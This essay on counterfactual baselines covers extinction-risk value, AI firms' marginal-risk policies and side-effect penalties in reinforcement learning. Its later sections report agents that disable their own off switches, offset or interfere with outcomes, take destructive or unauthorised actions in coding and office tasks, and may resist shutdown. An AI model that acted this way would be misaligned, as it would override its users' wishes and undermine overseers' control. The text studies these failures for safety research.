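Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. What survival secures is this century's value plus the expected value of all the later ones, v + v(1 − r)/r, which simplifies to v/r. The cut is therefore worth

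fr × v/r = fv

The risk r cancels out because a higher risk makes the same fractional cut larger in absolute terms but shortens the future that the cut protects by the same factor. With r = 0.2 and f = 0.1, the cut is 0.02 and the loss is 5v, so the cut is worth 0.1v, or a tenth of a century's value. With r = 0.002, the cut is 0.0002 and the loss is 500v, so the cut is still worth 0.1v. If the action removes a fixed number of percentage points instead of a fixed fraction, a higher risk lowers its value. One point is worth 0.05v when r is 0.2 and 0.5v when r is 0.02.

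This is a surprising result, because people usually argue for preventing extinction by saying that the risk is high. Many of them also believe that the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", in which humanity has the power to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control it. Suppose the risk is r this century and then falls for good to a lower level, s. Survival now secures v/s instead of v/r, so the same action is worth

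fr × v/s = fv × (r/s)

With r = 0.2, s = 0.001 and f = 0.1, the action is worth 20v. The same action cuts this century's risk from 20% to 18% in both cases, but it is now worth 20 centuries instead of a tenth of one. Its value is 200 times as large because risk is assumed to fall later by a factor of 200.

The value of reducing risk also depends on how long the dangerous period lasts. The table shows the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%.

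| Centuries of 20% risk, counting this one | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 20 | 200 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Making later centuries more valuable than this one has a smaller effect if the risk stays at 20%. The cut in risk is worth 0.5v if a century's value grows in proportion to its number, and 4.5v if it grows with the square of that number.

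### Will the danger pass?

Sagan was hopeful because humanity might become wise enough to handle its technology. Ord adds that civilisation as a whole could acquire virtues such as patience and unity even if individuals do not. Thorstad objects that neither explains how this would reduce the risk so far or so fast. On unity, he notes that at least two countries each contain more than 15% of the world's people, and several contain 5%. If a country with 5% began to care about everybody, it would have at most 20 times as many people to protect, so its reasons for preventing extinction would become at most 20 times stronger. This argument may be too strict, because a united world could also end arms races that no single country can stop. But Thorstad is right that hopes of growing wisdom don't give us a value for s.

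Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a stronger, economic argument for a time of perils. As people grow richer, an extra dollar of consumption is worth less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a larger share of their income on safety. In his model, risk may climb for several centuries but eventually falls towards zero, provided that safety spending reduces risk fast enough relative to how fast consumption raises it. Thorstad counts this among the best arguments for the view, but has two main doubts. First, consumption drives the risk in the model, while the people most worried about extinction fear new technologies such as engineered diseases. Safety research can itself create dangers; a method for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth, for example, could also steer one towards it. Second, the model assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, though each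 country has a reason to leave the expense to others.

Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total risk from natural causes this century at only one in 10,000, compared with one in six for all risks combined. A colony on Mars would help little against a disease that its enemies could ship there. Settlements many light years apart would be safer, but Thorstad expects them to take many millennia, and a dangerous period that lasted until then would not be short. He leaves aside the possibility that artificial intelligence could end the danger by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks.

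These objections make a short time of perils doubtful but not impossible, and even a small chance of one matters. Someone who gives it a 10% probability, and otherwise expects a constant 20% risk, should value the cut at 0.1 × 20v + 0.9 × 0.1v, or 2.09v. That is 21 times its value under constant risk, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% chance of a short time of perils. Thorstad's argument therefore reduces the value of preventing extinction by less than his constant-risk figure suggests. Two people can also agree on how much an organisation changed the risk this century but differ by a factor of 200 in their estimates of its impact, because they expect different levels of risk in later centuries.

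### Checking the claimant

Outsiders can't observe p<sub>0</sub>, but they can check whether anyone recorded an estimate of it before the outcome was known. In 1999 the consultancy Gartner predicted that in some countries up to two-thirds of businesses would suffer at least one failure in a critical system, according to Computerworld's *Gartner's global Y2K survey finds widespread disruptions likely*. The Cooperation Center predicted only limited trouble. Computerworld's *Y2K glitches likely, impact limited* quotes an analyst who thought it "ridiculous" that Italy and Spain could suddenly be ready. The Center was right, which gives its opinion of the bug more weight than if it had only explained the outcome afterward.

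A recorded estimate doesn't help if the person who recorded it gains from a high one, as the developers of forest projects did. The estimate also has to cover what would happen both with and without the action, since someone who forecast only a quiet new year could have believed either that the repairs would work or that there was little to repair. Even then, one quiet outcome cannot refute a forecast of a 20% risk, though a series of them can. If someone gives a 20% chance to each of 20 unrelated disasters in places that take no precautions, and those estimates are right, the chance that none of the disasters happens is only about 1%.

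The next comparison is with places that did not act, and the claimant should say how far the action affected them too. Swedes heard the same frightening news as everyone else, for example, and Bulgarian programmers could use American tools. No such place exists for extinction. The nearest substitutes are smaller disasters of the same kind, such as local outbreaks of disease, which can show whether a precaution works but not how likely the worst case was.

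When several organisations claim credit, their claims should also be compared with the whole risk. Suppose independent forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 20% without any of the organisations and 15% with all of them. Together they removed five percentage points of risk. If ten organisations each claim to have removed two points, their claims add up to 20, four times the total reduction. As with Victoria's $1 million gift, each claim could be correct by itself, but they can't all be shares of the five points. If the claims added up to 30 points, they couldn't be shares of any reduction, because there were only 20 points of risk to remove. An organisation might explain the excess by saying the original danger was greater than 20%, perhaps because someone more reckless would have taken its place. It should then have to show who thought so at the time.

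## What happens when the baseline is what competitors do?

"If I don't do it, someone else will" is an old excuse. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), where one of the people who might use it is a scientist taking a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist argues that refusing would only pass the job to the next applicant. The baseline therefore contains a replacement, and

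added harm = h − p × r

The scientist's added harm is h − pr, where h is the harm the scientist's work does, r is the harm a replacement would do, and p is the chance that a replacement takes the job. If the work leads to 100 deaths and an equally able replacement is certain, the added harm is zero. But employers usually hire the best applicant they can get, so the next one is probably worse at the job. If there is a 90% chance of finding someone whose work would lead to 80 deaths, the scientist adds 100 − (0.9 × 80) = 28 deaths.

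The formula also assumes that nothing the scientist does affects anyone else. If a respected colleague's acceptance makes weapons work look decent, or prompts a rival country to start its own programme, refusing would have left fewer people doing the work. A replacement who needed an extra year would also have delayed the weapon by a year. The excuse therefore works only if the replacement is certain to act, would do at least as much harm, and would behave the same whatever example or pace the scientist set. Even then, the scientist can claim only that the act made no difference, which Paul's killer could also claim, since Rivaille was waiting.

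### Before AI, or after everyone else's AI?

Companies that build advanced AI use a version of this argument when they decide how strongly to safeguard a new model. They often consider its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds relative to a baseline, instead of its total risk. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, describe two such baselines. The "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023, while the "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers were inconsistent in their safety policies about which baseline they meant.

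Suppose the yearly chance of a major biological attack would be 1% with 2023 technology, existing models have raised it to 3%, and a new model would raise it to 3.2%. The new model's increase is 0.2 percentage points against the post-AI baseline and 2.2 against the pre-AI one. A company that tolerates an increase of up to one point would release the model under the first comparison but not the second.

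### What the companies have written

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks describing which dangers they test for and how they will respond. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models.

| Company | Provision in force in October 2025 |
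|---|---|
| Anthropic | Might lower its safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | Could adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | May relax security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | Counts a model as critical only if the catastrophe would not happen without that particular model |
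| Microsoft | Considers what a model adds to available tools, including models anyone can download |
| Amazon | Asks how much a model helps beyond public research and existing tools, which may include other models |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI explained their reasoning in any detail. Anthropic argued that its own contribution to the risk would be small in such a case. OpenAI argued that a rival's unguarded system would limit how much good OpenAI's safeguards could do. OpenAI also promised to confirm the facts rigorously, announce any change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and stay more protective than the rival. The last promise prevents OpenAI from becoming the least protective developer, but its standard can still fall as the least protective developer's does.

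Meta's test has a different weakness. If two models could each help someone carry out the same attack, removing only one would not prevent the attack, so neither counts as critical. By the same reasoning, neither of the two foundations that could each have paid for a project alone had any impact.

A company that wants to relax its safeguards on these grounds has to make several judgements, and Williams and colleagues doubt it can make any of them reliably. It must first decide that the rival's model is dangerous enough to count. In May 2025 Anthropic was still unsure whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, and it had far better access to that model than to anyone else's. The company must also decide that the rival's safeguards are weaker, even though developers keep some of their safeguards secret.

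The developer must also decide that weakening its own safeguards would leave the total risk about the same. In the case of a terrorist seeking a weapon, this is true only if the terrorist already knows about the rival's model, can easily switch to it and gains nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. The harm from bad medical advice grows with the number of people who receive it, so a second model with weak safeguards does more damage even if the first is just as bad. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is nearly 2%.

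### Anthropic's new starting point

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023, left other companies' language models out of the baseline to avoid a race to the bottom, with an exception for an "extreme emergency". The company broadened the exception in 2024 and rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The current version (2026), in force since July, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

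Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that the new policy reverses Anthropic's default. Anthropic used to plan for strong safeguards and allow itself to lower them if rivals fell short. It now plans for weaker ones and will adopt the strongest only if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing, because the default then applies, and it is now the lower standard. The change concerns future safeguards, and Anthropic did not lower any it already had.

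If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model, the policy commits Anthropic to delay its own until it can make a strong case for safety. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, Anthropic must do the same, and delay if necessary. Neither commitment applies if one careless rival is close behind, though the policy says Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. A model is "highly capable" if it meets a threshold for automating AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met that threshold because of what it expected from future models. It did not think its newest released model had met it. Whether Anthropic has to delay a future model may therefore soon depend mainly on what it believes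 about its competitors.

The new policy does make the comparison easier to inspect. Anthropic must say when it thinks its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If it goes ahead despite high industry-wide risk partly because its own models add little, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'. If that argument plays a major role, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report. Williams and Freund were unhappy that Anthropic had dropped its earlier commitment to pause, but came to see the rewrite more favourably. They thought keeping both the commitment and its exception would have tempted the company to call an increase in risk small when it wasn't.

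### Twelve acceptable releases

Marginal risks can add up to a dangerous total even when each one is judged accurately. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe from AI starts at 1%, and a rule allows each release to add half a percentage point over the riskiest existing model. If each new model adds the full half point and becomes the baseline for the next, the risk after n releases is (1 + 0.5n)%.

| Release | Risk afterwards | Increase over the riskiest existing model | Increase over the starting level |
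|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 2nd | 2.0% | 0.5 points | 1.0 point |
| 6th | 4.0% | 0.5 points | 3.0 points |
| 12th | 7.0% | 0.5 points | 6.0 points |

All twelve releases pass, and the risk reaches 7%. If the baseline were fixed at the original 1%, the same allowance would stop the second release, and an allowance of two points would stop the fifth.

The moving baseline also gives developers a reason to split a large increase in risk into small ones. A developer whose next model would add two points can instead release four versions that add half a point each. The rule doesn't limit how often companies release models either, so six companies that each release two a year would raise the risk from 1% to 7% in a year. If every company underestimated its increase and each model added 0.7 points, the risk would reach 9.4%. One reckless developer can make the risk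 rise even faster by releasing a model that takes it straight to 5%, because the rule then allows everyone else to go to 5.5%.

If the developer of the twelfth model withdrew it, the risk would fall from 7% to 6.5%. If any other developer withdrew its model, the risk would stay at 7%, because a more dangerous model would remain. The twelfth developer can therefore truthfully say that its model accounts for half a percentage point of risk, and the others can truthfully say that theirs account for none. These figures add up to half a point, although the twelve models together raised the risk by six points.

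Glover made a similar point with an example in which a hundred bandits raid a village of a hundred people, each of whom has a bowl of a hundred beans for lunch. In the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's lunch, and the harm is obvious. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go hungry again, although no single bandit makes a noticeable difference to anyone's lunch.

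Some courts have rejected this defence. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who has spent time in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner can say the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet in some jurisdictions all five would be liable.

### Why not measure the total?

Defenders of using marginal risk answer that nobody can measure total risk. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note that American aviation rules allow failures that prevent safe flight and landing at most once per billion flight hours. They think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for a strict limit of that kind, and suggest that companies rely mainly on limits on what their models can do.

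This is a good reason to measure differences instead of totals, but not a reason to prefer a moving baseline to a fixed one, because a comparison with 2023's technology also measures a difference. Anthropic uses that comparison for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, asking whether a model can replace a rare specialist whom a team with only 2023's models would have needed. A fixed baseline has its own problems. Every year it gets harder to say what the world would be like with only 2023's technology, and a model identical to one that anyone can already download would fail the test even if blocking it protected nobody.

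The other defence is that one company's restraint may change little. In December 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that anyone could download, and its documentation mentioned no pre-release safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* judged that the model was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but warned that such releases strengthen the case for American companies to cut corners too.

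How much one company's restraint matters depends on how dangerous the others are. If five developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 4.9%, and stopping one removes about one percentage point, nearly all of that developer's own risk. If each has an 80% chance, the total is 99.97%, and stopping one removes only 0.13 points. The defence that competitors would cause the harm anyway is therefore strongest when disaster is nearly certain, but that would also be a strong argument for stopping all five. The defence is also stronger if the developers share methods that would fail together, and weaker if one company's restraint would lead others to slow down.

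### A careful company in a race

Some AI developers claim to make the world safer by taking part in AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the company he runs, Anthropic, was based on the belief that it could reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which it didn't exist. Other companies could adopt the safety methods it published, and would copy its good practices to compete for staff. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies nearly always become more interested in that practice. He also admits that a company can influence others more effectively when it is in the lead, and that being ahead "accelerates the field".

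Both effects belong in the comparison. Suppose a careful developer's influence removes c points of risk, its entry brings dangerous systems forward by t years, and each lost year of preparation adds s points. Its effect on the total risk is

change in risk = s × t − c

When c is 3 and s is 1, the developer makes the world safer if it speeds up the field by two years and more dangerous if it speeds it up by four. People who agree about how careful the developer is can therefore disagree about whether it helps.

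On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of racing to be first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, of quietly weakening its safety pledges, and of lobbying for self-serving regulation. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, had signed within days, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, which led the effort.

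The statement compares the company's conduct with its warnings and promises, while Amodei compares the actual world with one without Anthropic, so the statement does not directly answer his claim. Both could be right, just as the clinic in the hypothetical town saved ten lives and still missed its target by ten.

The organisers come closer to Amodei's question in their newsletter, where they argue that Anthropic, by focusing on coding, has advanced self-improving AI more aggressively than any other company. One of the signatories, the physicist Max Tegmark, accuses Anthropic of "driving the race" in The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Albergotti (2025) reports in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that the commentator Liron Shapira worries about the example Anthropic sets. If people who fear AI build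 it anyway, Shapira says, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI".

These objections challenge the assumption that rivals would have behaved the same without Anthropic, and people inside the industry have given them some support. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that in July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter saying that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". If that is true, each company's speed is part of the reason the others hurry. A researcher whose resignation was reported in Fortune (2026) said that Anthropic's staff were racing because they believed no rival would act as responsibly, a belief that any number of companies could hold about themselves but that could be true of at most one.

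The answer also depends on when the action is taken to begin. Amodei's claim covers everything since the company was founded, whereas the argument in Anthropic's policy against pausing starts from a race already under way. A company could have made the race worse by entering and still be right that dropping out now would be dangerous, just as the poisoner could save a life by knocking away the glass.

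### What would settle it?

The best evidence on whether Anthropic sped up AI development would be rivals' dated internal plans, which could show if they brought forward training or spending in response to it. Public release dates are much weaker evidence, because the whole field has been getting faster for many reasons. Anthropic's statement that it had met its research threshold supports the charge that it is accelerating AI, but doesn't show how fast its rivals would have moved without it. It would also help to know where Anthropic's staff and investors would otherwise have gone. If most would have built or funded similar systems elsewhere, Anthropic's entry sped up the field less.

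The record on Anthropic's influence is mixed. It published the first of the safety frameworks in September 2023. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar ones, and say that the frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But the exception for competitors also spread. Anthropic broadened its version in October 2024, and by the following April the frameworks of the other five companies in the table contained a similar exception. The order of events doesn't prove that anyone copied Anthropic in either case, but someone who credits it with the spread of the frameworks on that evidence should also consider blaming it for the spread of the exception.

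Lists of a company's good and bad deeds are less useful when the baseline is what competitors do. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes an exchange in which a critic, Nathan Calvin, listed $500 billion in computing deals and the abandoned commitment to slow down or stop. Amodei then cited costly choices such as strict filtering of biology questions and delaying a model called Mythos. His list is evidence that Anthropic will give up money for safety, but not that its rivals became safer as a result.

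A delay provides a more direct test. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic said it would put off training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. If rivals also slow down, that will suggest Anthropic's speed had been pushing them. If they keep to their plans, that will support the view that they would have gone ahead anyway. Telling these explanations apart would require a record of rivals' plans from before the announcement. It would probably also take several longer pauses, because six weeks is short enough for ordinary delays to hide any response.

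## What happens when a baseline is written into a machine's objective?

A company can leave its baseline vague, but a computer program that measures its own impact needs an exact one. From about 2017 to 2021, AI safety researchers tried to design such programs using reinforcement learning, in which a software agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most points. An agent that earns points only for carrying a box across a room will break a vase in its path if it loses no points for doing so. Designers cannot list everything an agent should leave alone, so the researchers tried a general penalty for changing the world.

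Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave the agent this reward at each step:

reward = r − β × d(s, b)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state of the world after the agent's action, and b is the baseline state at the same moment. The distance between s and b is d, and β is the weight on that distance. Suppose walking through the vase saves time worth 2 points, and the penalty for breaking either a vase or some eggs is 5 points. The agent will walk around the vase, but it will still break eggs to make an omelette worth 50 points.

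### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent starts work. Every later change counts against the agent, including changes it did not cause, which is why the doctor who slowed a worsening disease looked harmful. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, the world can never return to its starting state, so the agent can lower its penalty by taking the dish off the belt first, which they call *interference*.

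Under the no-action baseline, which assumes the agent did nothing from the start, the agent has no reason to touch the sushi, because the customer would have eaten it anyway. But the agent now has a reason to undo its own work, which Krakovna and colleagues call *offsetting*. In their example, the agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off the belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so keeping it intact departs from the baseline. Suppose the task lasts 20 steps and the agent loses 1 point for each step of departure.

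| What the agent does | Reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the vase off and leaves it there | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Takes the vase off, then puts it back, so that the world matches the baseline after four steps | 50 | 4 | 46 |

The agent earns the most by saving the vase, collecting the reward and then letting the vase break.

The *stepwise baseline* is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action, so the comparison restarts at every step. The agent loses points once for taking the vase off the belt. From then on, doing nothing means leaving the vase where it is, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

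A comparison that covers only one step misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole a moment later. By the time the vase breaks, it is already on the belt in the baseline too, so the agent never receives a penalty for breaking it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulated two futures for each action. One starts from the world after the action and the other from the world after a step of doing nothing, and the agent stays idle in both from then on. The vase breaks only in the first future, so the agent receives a penalty for the breakage when it puts the vase on the belt.

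### What the agents did

Krakovna and colleagues tested these baselines in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds in which an agent moves from square to square. They combined each baseline with several ways of measuring distance. *Unreachability* is how hard it would be to get from the present state to the baseline state. *Attainable utility* is how much the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals has changed. *Relative reachability*, their own proposal, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state:

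d(s, b) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0)

The sum runs over all states x in S. R(s, x) is 1 if the agent is already in state x, lower if x is many steps away, and 0 if the agent can never get there. If travel time doesn't count and breaking a vase puts four of ten states out of reach, the distance is 0.4.

Each agent practised for 10,000 rounds. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of the weight β and kept the one that produced the best behaviour, measured by a score the agent could not see. They also gave each agent a perfect simulator of what would happen if it did nothing. A poor estimate of the baseline therefore can't explain bad behaviour in these tests, and none of the eight weights would have prevented it.

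A third test required the agent to push a box out of its way, and the shortest route left the box stuck in a corner. The table gives the results for relative reachability when distant states count for less.

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi from the customer | Leaves the vase safe | Avoids the corner |
| No action | Leaves the sushi alone | Puts the vase back to break | Avoids the corner |
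| Stepwise | Leaves the sushi alone | Leaves the vase safe | Avoids the corner |

On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi test and 0.98 in the vase test. Agents with the penalties that failed those tests scored 0, so the penalties caused the behaviour they were meant to prevent. A penalty was still worth having, because the agent without one scored 0 in the box test.

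The distance measure also mattered. Unreachability did not lead to interference in the sushi test, because the starting state was out of reach whatever the agent did, so the penalty was always at its maximum. Unreachability failed the box test with every baseline because moving the box in either direction was irreversible, so pushing it into the corner carried no larger penalty than pushing it aside. Offsetting disappeared when the measure ignored changes the agent could reverse. The agent could always put the vase back later, so removing it incurred no penalty and the agent had no reason to offset.

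In another test, the agent could disable its own off switch. With the no-action baseline, agents penalized only for losing options disabled it, perhaps because a running agent has more options than one that has been switched off. Agents that were also penalized for gaining options left the switch alone, though such a penalty can also discourage useful changes.

These results show that when a program maximises a score containing a baseline, changing only the baseline can change what the program does. They are not evidence about charities or companies, whose staff have motives other than a score. The factories that made extra HFC-23 are much better evidence of how firms respond.

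### Closing the door behind you

The researchers soon began to criticize the stepwise baseline. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. With the stepwise baseline and simulated futures, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the agent has no incentive to close the door.

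If the baseline is a world where the agent never acts, the vase survives there, so the agent has a reason to close the door. Closing the door is a kind of offsetting, since it undoes the agent's earlier action. This case differs from the one with the belt because opening the door was only a means of getting to the shop, whereas keeping the vase intact was the whole purpose of taking it off the belt.

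Krakovna and colleagues then recommended the no-action baseline and proposed changing the task reward to deal with unwanted offsetting. In the vase example, the agent could earn 3 points for every step the vase spends off the belt, instead of 50 points for removing it. Leaving the vase off for all 20 steps would earn 60 − 20 = 40 points, while putting it back after one step would earn 3 − 4 = −1.

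By their definition, an agent has an incentive to interfere if, with no reward for the task, it could still score higher by departing from the baseline course of action than by following it. They proved that their method removes this incentive when actions have fixed outcomes. In a new sushi test, agents earned a bonus for keeping possible future tasks achievable. They took the sushi in every round without a baseline and in none with the no-action baseline. When a neural network estimated the bonus, the baseline reduced interference from 0.64 times per round to 0.05. It made no difference to how often agents broke vases or trapped boxes, which suggests that it serves to separate the agent's effects from everyone else's.

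*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) raised three objections to relying on the task reward. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore harmful side effects. Some tasks, such as running a factory, have no finished state to reward. An agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task has a reason to resist being switched off. The paper concluded that offsetting was still unsolved.

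How long ago the agent made the change matters too. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of this research, Naiff and Goel (2023) point out that reversing an old change can do serious harm because people may have made decisions that depend on it. As a compromise, they suggest that the agent plan several steps at a time and compare the whole plan with doing nothing over the same period. The agent would then have a reason to close the door on its way out, but not to undo something it did years ago.

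### When doing nothing causes a crash

Both the no-action and the stepwise baseline assume that doing nothing is a sensible comparison. This is usually true for a cleaning robot, but a car on a motorway will crash if its driver does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that an agent driving on a winding road would not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee would also have spilled in the crash caused by doing nothing. A better baseline would have the car follow the road, but a designer would have to work out a suitable default for every new task.

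The researchers disagree about what the baseline should represent. Lindner and colleagues want it to represent safe behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) want it to represent only what happens by default, even if that is bad, because they see its purpose as leaving out effects the agent did not cause. A safe baseline would count the coffee against the agent, but it would also depend on a judgement about how the agent ought to behave, much as the clinic's contract did.

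As in Back-Up, "doing nothing" can mean either that the agent sits idle or that it was never there. Lindner and colleagues note that the two can differ for machines too, because an agent's mere presence may affect its surroundings.

Distance from a baseline also doesn't show whether a change is good or bad. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, a chemical plant penalized for the mass of its waste would release a little poison rather than a larger mass of harmless oxygen. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a gridworld where a person is trapped in a large vat. In one layout, the vat stood on the agent's shortest route, and an agent rewarded only for reaching its goal smashed the vat and freed the person 98.7% of the time. A side-effect penalty cut this to 0.3%. The agent had learned to avoid breaking the vat, and its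 reward didn't account for the person inside. Adding a reward based on the trapped person's situation raised the rescue rate to 99.8%.

### A baseline with many possible outcomes

In the sushi restaurant, the world without the agent always unfolds the same way. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) is a less predictable test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. A small disturbance can spread across the whole board, and some levels contain "spawners" that create new cells at random.

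Wainwright and Eckersley therefore used a range of outcomes as the no-action baseline. They ran a copy of each level without the agent, recorded 1,000 successive states, and did the same with the level the agent had left behind. They compared how often each type of cell appeared in each place. Even two runs without an agent differed by about 10% of the average number of randomly generated cells.

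They used this method only to score agents, because it takes too much computation for training. During training, the agents paid a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. With spawners on the board, the agents soon accumulated large penalties for changes they had not caused, and these outweighed the reward for the task. In a region that was empty except for spawners, the penalty favored destroying them over letting new patterns grow. This is the same interference as in the sushi restaurant, but in a much more complicated world.

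Lindner and colleagues explain how unpredictability can also keep an agent from acting. If any movement eventually changes the weather, every action leads to a world very different from the no-action world and carries a heavy penalty. A designer who lowers β to get the agent moving may also let it do real damage. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions instead of comparing two particular histories, and they credit the idea to Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein.

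An agent can still have a reason to interfere when its baseline averages over chance events. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) imagine a room where there is a 10% chance that a person walks in and knocks over a vase. In the average no-action world, the vase is 90% intact. If the person knocks it over, the actual world is far from that average, so the agent has a reason to step in. The right baseline would be a world in which the same person walks in and the agent does nothing. A programmer can arrange this in a simulation by reusing the random numbers, but nobody knows how to do it outside one.

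### From penalties to permissions

Most AI agents now run on language models and work with email, calendars and computer code. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) observe that research on these agents has mostly looked for side effects when testing them. Their method trains small models without using an imagined comparison world. Each tool carries a label for what it does, and the agent must ask the user before doing anything irreversible, such as deleting an event or sending an email. Before this training, one model deleted or sent something 94 times in a test without asking. Training helped, but the habit of asking carried over only partly to tools the model had not seen.

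Something like interference has appeared in commercial systems. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when a user edited files while the model was working. OpenAI trained the new model with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded it for leaving those edits alone. Undoing a user's edits resembles taking the sushi off the belt, but OpenAI doesn't attribute the behaviour to a baseline, and its remedy rewarded one specific kind of restraint. OpenAI later reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions in browsing and workplace tests.

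Some researchers now compare an agent's actions with what the user allowed. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes tests of 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised and counted any others as collateral damage. For example, an agent asked to cancel one meeting might cancel the whole series. Unauthorised changes occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The second figure falls to 4.1% if we exclude tasks where the request was ambiguous and the agent should have asked a question first. The overall rate ranged from 5.5% to 25.9% across models, although the models completed similar shares of the tasks.

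A list of permissions avoids several of the gridworld problems. If the user asks the agent to send an email, sending it changes the world but doesn't count against the agent. Taking the sushi would count against the agent no matter what the customer was going to do with it, so nobody has to predict what would have happened otherwise. But the list shows only whether the agent kept to its instructions, not how much harm it did. An agent with permission to open the front door would pass even if it left the door open and the wind broke the vase.

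## Which rules make a baseline hard for one actor to manipulate?

The paper mills in Maine raised their baselines by buying more power, and forest developers raised theirs by choosing which land to compare with their own. Neither could have done this if someone else had calculated the baselines from information the mills and developers couldn't affect.

Suppose a funder pays an actor p(V − b), where p is the price of one unit of impact, V is the value of the actual outcome and b is the value of the baseline. The actor has to choose between actions x and y. If b is the same either way, it cancels, as it does whenever people compare several options against one baseline, and the difference in payment is

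p[V(x) − V(y)]

The action that pays more is therefore always the one with the better outcome, and the actor can raise its payment only by raising V. This is the *independence principle*. It covers what the actor says as well as what it does, since making a false report is just another action. If b does depend on the choice, the difference becomes

p[V(x) − V(y)] + p[b(y) − b(x)]

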